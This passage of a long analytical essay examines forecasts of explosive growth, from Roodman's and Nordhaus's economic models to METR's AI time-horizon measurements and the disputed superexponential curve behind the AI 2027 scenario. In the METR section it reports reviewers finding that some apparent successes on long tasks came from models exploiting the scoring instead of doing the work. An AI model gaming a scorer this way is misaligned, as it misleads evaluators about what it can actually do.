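### Figures for years without statistics

Most of the acceleration in the output series took place before anyone measured output. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of the bare cost of living. For many dates before 1500 he has estimates of population but not of income, so he fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His estimate of income per person therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became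 richer.

The population estimates are partly guesses too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Roodman uses for the early periods, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because demographers have often copied and adjusted each other's figures. One database of historical population gives an uncertainty of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

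Roodman gave the older figures less weight and tested how much they mattered. Lowering them all in line with their uncertainty moved the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising them all moved it to 2043. So a general tendency to guess too high or too low would make little difference. The test is less informative about errors that go in different directions at different dates, which could create or hide an acceleration. Such errors affect the case for a hyperbola more than they affect its date, which depends heavily on the economy's current size and growth rate.

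### Davidson's three stories

Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman also worked. He asked whether explosive growth, which he defined as output growing by more than 30% a year, would occur before 2100, rather than when output would become infinite.

Davidson described three ways to interpret the historical record. In the "standard story", income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and will keep growing at roughly that rate. In the "explosive growth story", the annual growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so it could reach 30% within decades. Many simple curves with a rising growth rate fit the data, so this forecast does not depend on choosing a hyperbola. In the "ignorance story", nobody understands growth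 well enough to rule out another large increase in the rate.

The data alone are not enough to tell these curves apart, because the recent figures cover a short period and the older ones, which cover a long period, are less reliable. Davidson therefore turned to the causes of growth. He argued that the demographic transition broke the feedback between people and ideas around 1880, and that AI able to replace human workers could restore it. More output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas. On this view, growth would be hyperbolic again only if AI restored the feedback.

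The economists in the survey that Davidson consulted did not expect explosive growth. Each thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too.

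### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If a change in the causes of growth is what matters, a forecaster can look for signs of it directly. The economist William Nordhaus did this for the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017), which divides the economy's inputs into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else, chiefly labour. If information capital can easily replace the other inputs, its share of production rises and growth accelerates. In a simulation where technology improves by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

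Nordhaus counts growth of 20% a year as a singularity. In his model, once nearly all production comes from capital, output per unit of capital grows exponentially. The growth rate then also grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, which has no blow-up date. He derived six tests from the model.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ease of replacement close to the dividing line | Ambiguous |
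| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | It has grown slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Its share has risen, though computer equipment's has fallen | Positive |
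| Unmeasured digital progress boosts other industries | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

In the simulation, growth reaches 20% when capital earns about 80% of all income. Nordhaus extended the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line and found that it would reach that level around 2100. The share of information capital gave a later date. He put the singularity a century or more away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the same figure from the version he published in 2021.

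The productivity test is the strongest evidence because the hypothesis predicts faster growth. The date is much weaker evidence because it comes from a straight line through capital's share, which assumes none of the acceleration that the hypothesis predicts.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, points out that the tests do not distinguish growth with a blow-up date from growth without one. In his model, the data could give little warning of a blow-up. Machine intelligence starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months while people design it. After ten years it reaches the human level and takes over the design work, and 2.2 years later it becomes infinite. Data from the first ten years would fit an exponential perfectly. Kendiukhov expects a real handover to be gradual, in which case the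 curve on a logarithmic chart would start to bend upwards earlier.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats this kind of check every month. It has kept three of Nordhaus's tests and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because automation could raise or lower it. Each machine might eventually produce more, for example, which would lower the ratio. In July 2026 the lab rated six of its 12 indicators neutral, including growth in output and productivity, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It saw no decisive evidence overall.

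The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising since long before modern AI. They count as strong because the lab compares them with a world in which the rise had stopped in 2010, so they show that an old trend has continued, not that it has accelerated.

### When does an S-curve bend?

An S-curve is useful for forecasting only if forecasters roughly know its ceiling and its inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up, and they can't determine either from early data. This limits the usefulness of a common objection to forecasts of explosive growth, that every exponential is really an S-curve. The objection is even more likely to be right about a hyperbola, because no real quantity can follow one to infinity, but the same limitation applies.

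The earlier logistic curve, which starts at 1, bends in year 11 and has a ceiling of 5, shows the difficulty. Three readings are enough to fit such a curve. In the table, only the middle of the three readings has an error.

| Years of the readings | Error in the middle reading | Fitted ceiling | Fitted inflexion point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 and 6 | 1% too high | 3.5 | year 6 |
| 0, 3 and 6 | 1% too low | 15 | year 26 |
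| 0, 3 and 6 | 2% too low | none | none (blow-up in year 26) |
| 0, 6 and 12 | 1% too high | 4.6 | year 10 |
| 0, 6 and 12 | 1% too low | 5.6 | year 13 |

With data up to year 6, an error of 1% either way puts the estimated bend anywhere from the present to 20 years ahead. An error of 2% makes a true S-curve look like growth with a blow-up date. Six more years of data narrow the range to about three years, but by then the bend has already happened.

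The percentage growth rate gives an earlier sign, because in a logistic curve it declines from the start. Here it falls from 10% a year to 8.2% in year 6 and 6.3% at the bend. But growth rates are noisier than levels. If each yearly figure can be wrong by 1%, the growth between two of them can be wrong by about two percentage points, which is more than the decline over the first six years.

The inflection point of an S-curve isn't enough to determine its ceiling, because the relation between the two depends on the type of curve. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the quantity can still double. The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, reaches it at 37% of its ceiling, so the quantity can still grow by a factor of 2.7. Real growth can also stop abruptly, or pick up again when a new technology replaces the old one.

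For these reasons an exponential is often the better choice for a short forecast, even for someone certain that growth will end. It needs fewer constants, and a forecaster can state how many years ahead it is meant to apply. An S-curve has the advantage that the forecaster must name a limit. The usual mistake is to let the curve-fitting program choose that limit from data that contain no bend. This tends to put the end of growth too near the present, as happened with Raymond Pearl's ceilings for world population. A better limit comes from knowledge of what is growing. For example, the number of households caps the number of homes with a telephone, and a forecaster can count households long before telephone sales slow.

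## AI time-horizon forecasts that reach infinity

The best-known AI forecast with a blow-up date is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. In one branch of the model behind it, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Only 11 data points were available when the group drew the curve.

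### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. METR times people with the right expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a falling S-curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which the AI 2027 model uses, is shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

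The figures in the table are 50% horizons. Most come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured older models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
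| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last range covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Only 31 of the 228 were supposed to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks illegitimate, because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

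As of October 2026, according to Metavert, METR still had no time horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some people had failed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would more than double or halve every horizon. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's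 human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Is the trend exponential or faster?

METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shorter recent doubling times may reflect real acceleration, but they also depend on which tasks are in the test. METR's older task set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the change of tasks shortened both estimates by about a fifth.

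These figures are compatible with the AI 2027 assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months. Under that assumption, the first doubling took 6.3 months and the latest about 2.8 months, or 85 days, which is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024. The figures are equally compatible with a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one in 2023 or 2024.

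The second explanation has a plausible cause, since around then AI companies began to train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and such training works best. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post whose title puts growth at tenfold a year, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget.

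METR's November update still found exponential growth, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Metavert gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 129 days in October, with a margin of 104 to 158 days, barely changed since January. But few new models had entered the calculation, and a gentle acceleration would be hard to detect.

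A doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years came from the scale. Later models are past it, but the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

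### The AI 2027 curve

The model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of its best engineers much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two methods, the forecasters choose the time horizon such an AI would need and calculate when the trend reaches it. They give 40 to 45% weight each to an exponential and to a curve they call superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The remaining weight goes to slower growth. The 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

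The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation, which the write-up had not given. Let H0 be the starting horizon, T0 the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time t taken by n doublings is a geometric series, like the one for the computers that design faster computers:

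- t = T0·(1 − (1 − α)^n) / α
- (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T0
- n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

After n doublings the horizon is H0·2^n. Since 2 to the power ln x is the same as x to the power ln 2, this becomes

H = H0·(1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

If α is between 0 and 1, the exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T0/α. With the model's numbers, this happens at 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The exponent is −6.58, so the horizon in minutes is 15/(1 − t/45)^6.58. This is hyperbolic growth with a returns exponent of about 1.15.

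The table converts horizons into working time, with 2,000 hours in a year.

| Month | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 years | 161 hours |
| 45 | no value | 256 hours |
| 60 | no value | 1.3 years |

After a year, the curves differ by about a fifth, which is far less than the margin of error on any measured horizon. Two years later, the horizon is five years on one curve and a week and a half on the other.

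The forecasters stopped the curve well before its blow-up date, at the horizon needed for a superhuman coder, so no simulation reaches infinity. Nikola Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland put it at 10 years. The exponential takes 45 months to reach the lower requirement and 73 to reach the higher one, while the curve with a blow-up date takes 29 and 37. The approaching infinity therefore still affects the forecast. An 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast date by less than eight months on that curve, compared with more than two years under the exponential.

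The 45 months are also months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model assumes that AI speeds up its own development, from 1.1 times the pace without AI in early 2025 to many times that pace when the superhuman coder arrives, so the calendar date is earlier. It applies this feedback to every branch, which is why titotal complains that the "exponential" branch is not exponential either. The assumed speed of research rises exponentially with the progress already made, which is the e^y rule in Ord's table. If the forecasters had let the feedback continue past the superhuman coder, this branch would therefore have had a blow-up date as well.

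### Does the starting horizon matter?

The blow-up date T0/α does not depend on the starting horizon H0, which titotal considers absurd. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and a superhuman coder required a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would reach it before the end of 2029. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

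Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings. This delays the exponential curve by 13 years, but on the curve that reaches infinity it delays a 10-year horizon by only eight months, from month 37 to just before month 45.

The forecasters replied that titotal had changed the AI's time horizon without changing the doubling time, which depends on it. In their view, a less capable AI should be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. By that logic, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and the blow-up would be some 160 years away.

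They are right about the mathematics, which is the same for any power law. A lower starting level postpones the blow-up if the growth rule stays fixed, but makes no difference if the current growth rate stays fixed, because t* depends only on that rate and r. The Reddit user kept the growth rate fixed in the experiment, and so implicitly changed the rule.

However, the reply doesn't make the date any more reliable, because the date still depends entirely on T0 and α. METR's data put some limits on T0, and the forecasters gave it an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. With α at 10%, that range alone puts the blow-up anywhere from month 25 to month 90. The data limit α much less, and the original model had no range for it. The blow-up would come in month 90 if α were 5%, and in month 30 if it were 15%. A graph on the AI 2027 website used 15%, a value that neither of the model's methods had produced.

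### Where the 10% came from

To show how little the data could support the choice, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 points. One has the AI 2027 form, with an α of 8.4%. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", is finite at every date. Its exponent has a squared term, as in Ord's example of growth that gains ten percentage points a month. Both curves have three adjustable constants and fit almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

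The forecasters had therefore relied mostly on other arguments. One was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. As titotal pointed out, this makes recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against acceleration. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was the recent fall in METR's doubling time, which the forecasters later accepted was weak evidence.

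They stood by two arguments and said in their late 2025 reply that they should have given superexponential growth more weight.

The first argument starts with an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon is infinite, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If such an AI is possible with some finite amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the horizon must become infinite at that amount. METR had already made this argument in its own paper. It implies faster-than-exponential growth near that point but does not show how early the acceleration begins. Horizons could follow an exponential up to tasks of several years and only then accelerate beyond it. Lifland thinks such a late acceleration is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

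The second argument concerns skills. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends largely on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to learn piece by piece, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. People use these skills throughout any long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve on all long tasks together. In response, titotal argues that AI learns from examples, and that the internet has many more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's. An amateur might piece together a one-week job by copying, but a one-year job takes experience.

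No measurements show who is right about tasks that take months or years. Fithian's result is a reason not to assume that difficulty changes smoothly. Going from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks was unusually easy for AI models, and the next tenfold increase was harder, so the doublings did not steadily become easier over that range.

### Corrections worth two years

The error with the largest known effect was in the feedback from AI research, not in the 10%. The program raised the speed of research from 1.1 to its final value, 8.5 in Lifland's version, in equal proportional steps, so the speed halfway was the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the steps only to the extra speed due to AI, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That makes the extra speed 0.87 halfway, and the total 1.87.

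Running the model backwards exposed the mistake, because it gave a research speed of about 0.6 for 2022, although a speed of 1 is supposed to mean no help from AI. Correcting the mistake delayed the median date of the superhuman coder by nine months. The correction also made the superexponential curve fit the older data better, which the forecasters admit was partly luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing.

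This correction, along with others from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and the group itself, moved the median in Lifland's version of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid both critics $500 and maintained that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but a median that moves by more than two years when outsiders check the program is too imprecise to support the year in the scenario's title.

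### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's old model. It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way. The reduction per doubling, α, which the old model had set at 10%, is now expressed through a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, equal to 1 − α. This is the effort each doubling of the horizon takes compared with the last. If d is 1, all doublings are equally hard. The median estimate was 0.92, which makes each doubling 8% easier than the last.

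The model measures effort in effective compute instead of months. On a logarithmic scale, infinitely many doublings of the time horizon take 12.5 times the increase in effective compute that the first doubling takes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a particular level of effective compute rather than on a set date. If companies stopped adding computing power and improving algorithms before reaching that level, the horizon would stay finite.

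Lifland was dissatisfied with a constant factor. He expected, from his experience with coding projects, that doublings would become noticeably easier only once tasks last weeks or months. When he estimated the relative difficulty of doublings without knowing what his estimates implied for d, the formula turned out to be too optimistic about short tasks. He kept the formula because he had found no better one that was as simple.

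The table shows how much this factor matters. Its entries are months from the start, assuming an initial 80% horizon of one hour, a first doubling that takes four months, steady growth in effective compute and no feedback from AI research.

| Horizon required | Equally hard (d = 1) | 8% easier (d = 0.92) | 10% easier (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 | 30 | 27 |
| 3 years | 50 | 32 | 29 |
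| 10 years | 57 | 35 | 31 |
| Infinite | never | 50 | 40 |

If the required horizon is one year, assuming equally hard doublings makes the forecast date 14 months later than it is with d = 0.92. If the required horizon is ten years, the date is 22 months later. Feedback from AI research would shorten these gaps, because the extra progress would come when research is already faster. If the required horizon is infinite, there is a date with d = 0.92 but none with equally hard doublings.

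In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's version and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the table, the lower requirement brings the date forward by six months if doublings are equally hard, but by only about two if d is 0.92.

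By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses". The first is that it is unclear what horizon, if any finite one, would be enough to automate coding. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates in the update that AI doubles their speed and that the extra speed doubles every five months. If that pace held, engineers would be 33 times as fast as without AI after 25 months. The forecaster still has to choose a threshold, but it can be a finite speed-up, and growth with a constant doubling time does not reach infinity in finite time.

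The group's most recent forecast depends even less on the shape of the horizon curve. METR estimated in early November 2026 that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect that an AI will outperform the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

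The scenario had earlier seemed to be running late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. Neither comparison tests whether the time horizon reaches infinity at a finite date, because the scenario could turn out right about 2027 even if every doubling of the horizon is as hard as the last.

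### What would an infinite time horizon mean?

Part of the dispute is over what "a thousand-year task" means. To titotal, it is a very difficult task that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years of working alone. On this reading, an AI that could do it would be a superintelligence, and an infinite horizon would be absurd. After readers pointed out that some software already contains a thousand person-years of work, titotal changed "superintelligence" to "extremely powerful". The AI 2027 curve passes a thousand years in month 41, four months before the blow-up.

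The forecasters measure a task only by how long people take over it. In their sense, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do tasks of any length that people can do, with a high enough success rate, even if there are other things it can't do. They imagine human coders sped up a hundredfold, who could each make a hundred attempts at a task in the time a normal person needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 87% of the time, so the coder passes the 80% success threshold at every length. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that the chance of success doesn't keep falling as tasks get longer, and that the coder can recognise a success, which is often the hard part of a long project.

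An AI can have an infinite time horizon without being perfectly reliable. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Now suppose it gets better at recovering from its mistakes, so that its success rate levels off at some minimum as tasks get longer, instead of falling to zero.

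| Minimum success rate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 40% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 49% | 50 hours | 39 minutes |
| 50% | infinite | 40 minutes |
| 79% | infinite | 20 hours |
| 80% | infinite | infinite |

If the AI's minimum success rate, however long the task, rises by one percentage point a month, both horizons follow hyperbolas, but the 50% horizon becomes infinite two and a half years before the 80% one. When the 50% horizon becomes infinite, the AI still fails half of all very long tasks. The infinity comes from measuring ability as a length of task, just as an engineer's time between failures becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero.

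The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would widen enormously as an AI approached this point, but Metavert reports that METR has found the two growing in step. The gap would stay constant if the horizons instead reached infinity because the AI's rate of fatal mistakes per hour fell to zero. That would require perfect reliability, which is what Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean.

METR's standard method would report a finite horizon in either case as long as the fitted S-curve slopes downwards, because such a curve always crosses 50% somewhere. Researchers also could not time people on tasks lasting centuries, so they would have to infer an infinite horizon from success rates that stop falling as tasks get longer.

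Even then, the infinity would apply only to the kind of task in the test. Ord warned that AI could reach perfect reliability on one kind of task and still lack other abilities. Time horizons already differ greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

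Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap for ordinary work. The 80% horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are 111 times those that OpenAI reports from its internal research and 114 times Google's. The comparison is rough, and a high success threshold can exaggerate the gap. If AI fails a fifth of a company's tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or missing access, it has no 80% horizon, however well it does the rest.

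In its November update, METR tested some abilities that a computer cannot easily check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is part of AI research, so an infinite horizon on tasks with checkable answers would not by itself let AI take over all of its own development.

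## What ends accelerating growth, and how early

A few measures, such as the average time between a machine's failures, can become infinite. Any other measure that follows a curve towards a blow-up date must leave the curve before that date. When it leaves and what it does next depend on what limits its growth.

### Limits on size, yearly gains and percentage growth

Ord distinguishes a limit on how large a quantity can become from limits on how fast it can grow. A maximum size produces a plateau. If the amount gained per year has a maximum, growth eventually becomes linear. If the percentage growth rate has a maximum, growth eventually becomes exponential.

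The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) is convenient for comparing them, because in year 9 it has reached 10, is gaining 10 a year and is growing at 100% a year. In the table, each limit takes effect at that moment. (Growth of 100% a year compounds continuously here, so the quantity multiplies by 2.7 every year.)

| Year | No limit | Size at most 10 | Gain at most 10 a year | Growth at most 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
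| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| 10 | no value | 10 | 20 | 27 |
| 15 | no value | 10 | 70 | 4,034 |
| 20 | no value | 10 | 120 | about 599,000 |

The columns are identical until year 9, so you can't tell from earlier data which limit is coming. The argument that nothing can grow to infinity by a certain date proves only that growth must stop being hyperbolic. It could still be exponential at 100% a year.

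In a power law with exponent r, a limit on the growth rate takes effect 1/((r − 1)g) years before the blow-up date, where g is the maximum annual growth rate. With r = 2, a maximum of 100% a year takes effect one year before that date, and a maximum of 20% takes effect five years before. Human populations can grow by at most about 5% a year, a limit that takes effect 20 years before, which is why von Foerster's population curve became impossible in 2007. If the world economy followed a power law with Roodman's exponent of 1.55 and could not grow faster than 30% a year, it would leave the curve about six years before the blow-up date.

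Ord thinks a floor on generation time is a particularly likely cause of such a limit. Suppose no research cycle can take less than a week. If each cycle adds the same amount, growth approaches a linear rate of 52 times that amount a year. If each cycle adds 1%, growth approaches an exponential rate of 68% a year, and Ord finds such a steady percentage gain quite plausible. If the percentage gain per cycle keeps rising, growth remains superexponential despite the floor, but by Ord's theorem it has no blow-up date.

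### The height of the ceiling and the date

A real plateau rarely arrives as suddenly as the one in the table. The factor that gradually slows the logistic curve can also damp a hyperbola:

dy/dt = k·y²·(1 − y/K)

Here K is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than K, the factor 1 − y/K is close to 1 and growth is almost hyperbolic. Dividing the speed by y gives the percentage growth rate, k·y·(1 − y/K). This rate is zero at y = 0 and y = K, and peaks at y = K/2, where it equals k·K/4.

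The speed, k·(y² − y³/K), peaks later, at y = 2K/3, where its derivative with respect to y, k·(2y − 3y²/K), is zero. Between K/2 and 2K/3, the quantity gains more every year although its percentage growth rate is already falling, so someone who watches only the yearly gains will notice the slowdown late.

Adding up the time spent at each level gives the date at which the quantity reaches y:

t = (1/k)·(1/y0 − 1/y) + (1/(k·K))·ln[y·(K − y0) / (y0·(K − y))]

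The part before the plus sign is the time the undamped hyperbola would take. The rest is the delay caused by the ceiling, K. Because this part is divided by K, a high ceiling causes hardly any delay until the quantity is extremely close to it.

The table compares this curve with a logistic one. Both start at 1 with k = 0.1 per year, so without a ceiling both would initially grow at 10% a year.

| Ceiling K | Logistic curve reaches K/2 | Damped hyperbola reaches K/2 | Hyperbola's peak growth rate |
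|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 22 | year 10.2 | 25% a year |
| 100 | year 46 | year 10.3 | 250% a year |
| 1,000 | year 69 | year 10.05 | 2,500% a year |
| 1,000,000 | year 138 | year 10.0001 | 2,500,000% a year |

Raising the ceiling from 10 to a million delays the logistic curve's halfway point by 116 years, but moves the damped hyperbola's halfway point about ten weeks earlier. The undamped hyperbola is 1 year from its blow-up at y = 10 and 0.01 year, or less than four days, from it at y = 1,000, so it passes through all the levels above 1,000 in less than four days.

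A forecaster who trusts the hyperbola can therefore predict when the turning point will come without knowing the ceiling, but cannot predict how large the quantity will be by then.

This depends on r being well above 1. With r = 1.1 and the same initial growth of 10% a year, the blow-up comes in year 100. The quantity reaches 10 about 79 years before the blow-up, 1,000 about 50 years before and a million about 25 years before, so the height of the ceiling can change the date when growth ends by decades. The AI 2027 curve has an exponent of about 1.15 and blows up after 45 months. If time horizons stopped growing at 1,000 times their starting value, or 250 hours, they would stop about 16 months before that.

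Ord's general version of damping subtracts from the growth rule any term that starts out negligible and eventually catches up with it. The term could represent a system running out of room for improvement, or the strain of growing size or complexity, which might stop growth long before the system was close to perfect.

### Ord's four phases

An intelligence explosion could run into a floor on generation time and later a ceiling on capability. Ord expects that this would produce four phases:

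- an exponential at the speed of human research
- a period of acceleration, as AI takes over more of the work and research cycles get shorter
- a much faster exponential, once the cycles cannot get any shorter
- a plateau, as capability nears its ceiling

Ord gives no dates or sizes for the phases, but we can calculate some from the model of computers designing faster computers. In that model, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, starting from two years. Suppose also that no doubling can take less than a month and that speed can rise at most about a millionfold.

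| Phase | Doubling time | Speed at the end | Phase ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 2 years | 1 | month 0 |
| Acceleration | falls from 2 years to 6 weeks | 32 | month 46.5 |
| Machine-speed exponential | 1 month | about 1 million | month 61.5 |
| Plateau | none | about 1 million | |

Without limits, the model reaches infinity in month 48. That is a good estimate of when the pace changes, since the machine-speed phase begins six weeks earlier. But the acceleration accounts for only five of the twenty doublings. The other fifteen come from steady exponential growth, which the original model does not contain. (A gradual approach to the ceiling would stretch out the last few.)

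The order of the phases also depends on the numbers. If speed could rise only twentyfold, the computers would reach their ceiling while still accelerating, and the machine-speed exponential would never begin.

### What physicists read into a singularity

In Ord's phases, growth continues in a different form. Physicists who study finite-time singularities often expect a sharper break. Johansen and Sornette regard singularities as idealisations that never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition", and compare them to the critical points at which matter changes phase.

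One example is Euler's disk, a heavy coin spun on a table. As it settles, it rattles faster and faster, and in the ideal model it completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time before coming to rest. A real coin speeds up in much the same way until air drag and contact with the table cap its speed, and then it stops abruptly after a finite number of rotations.

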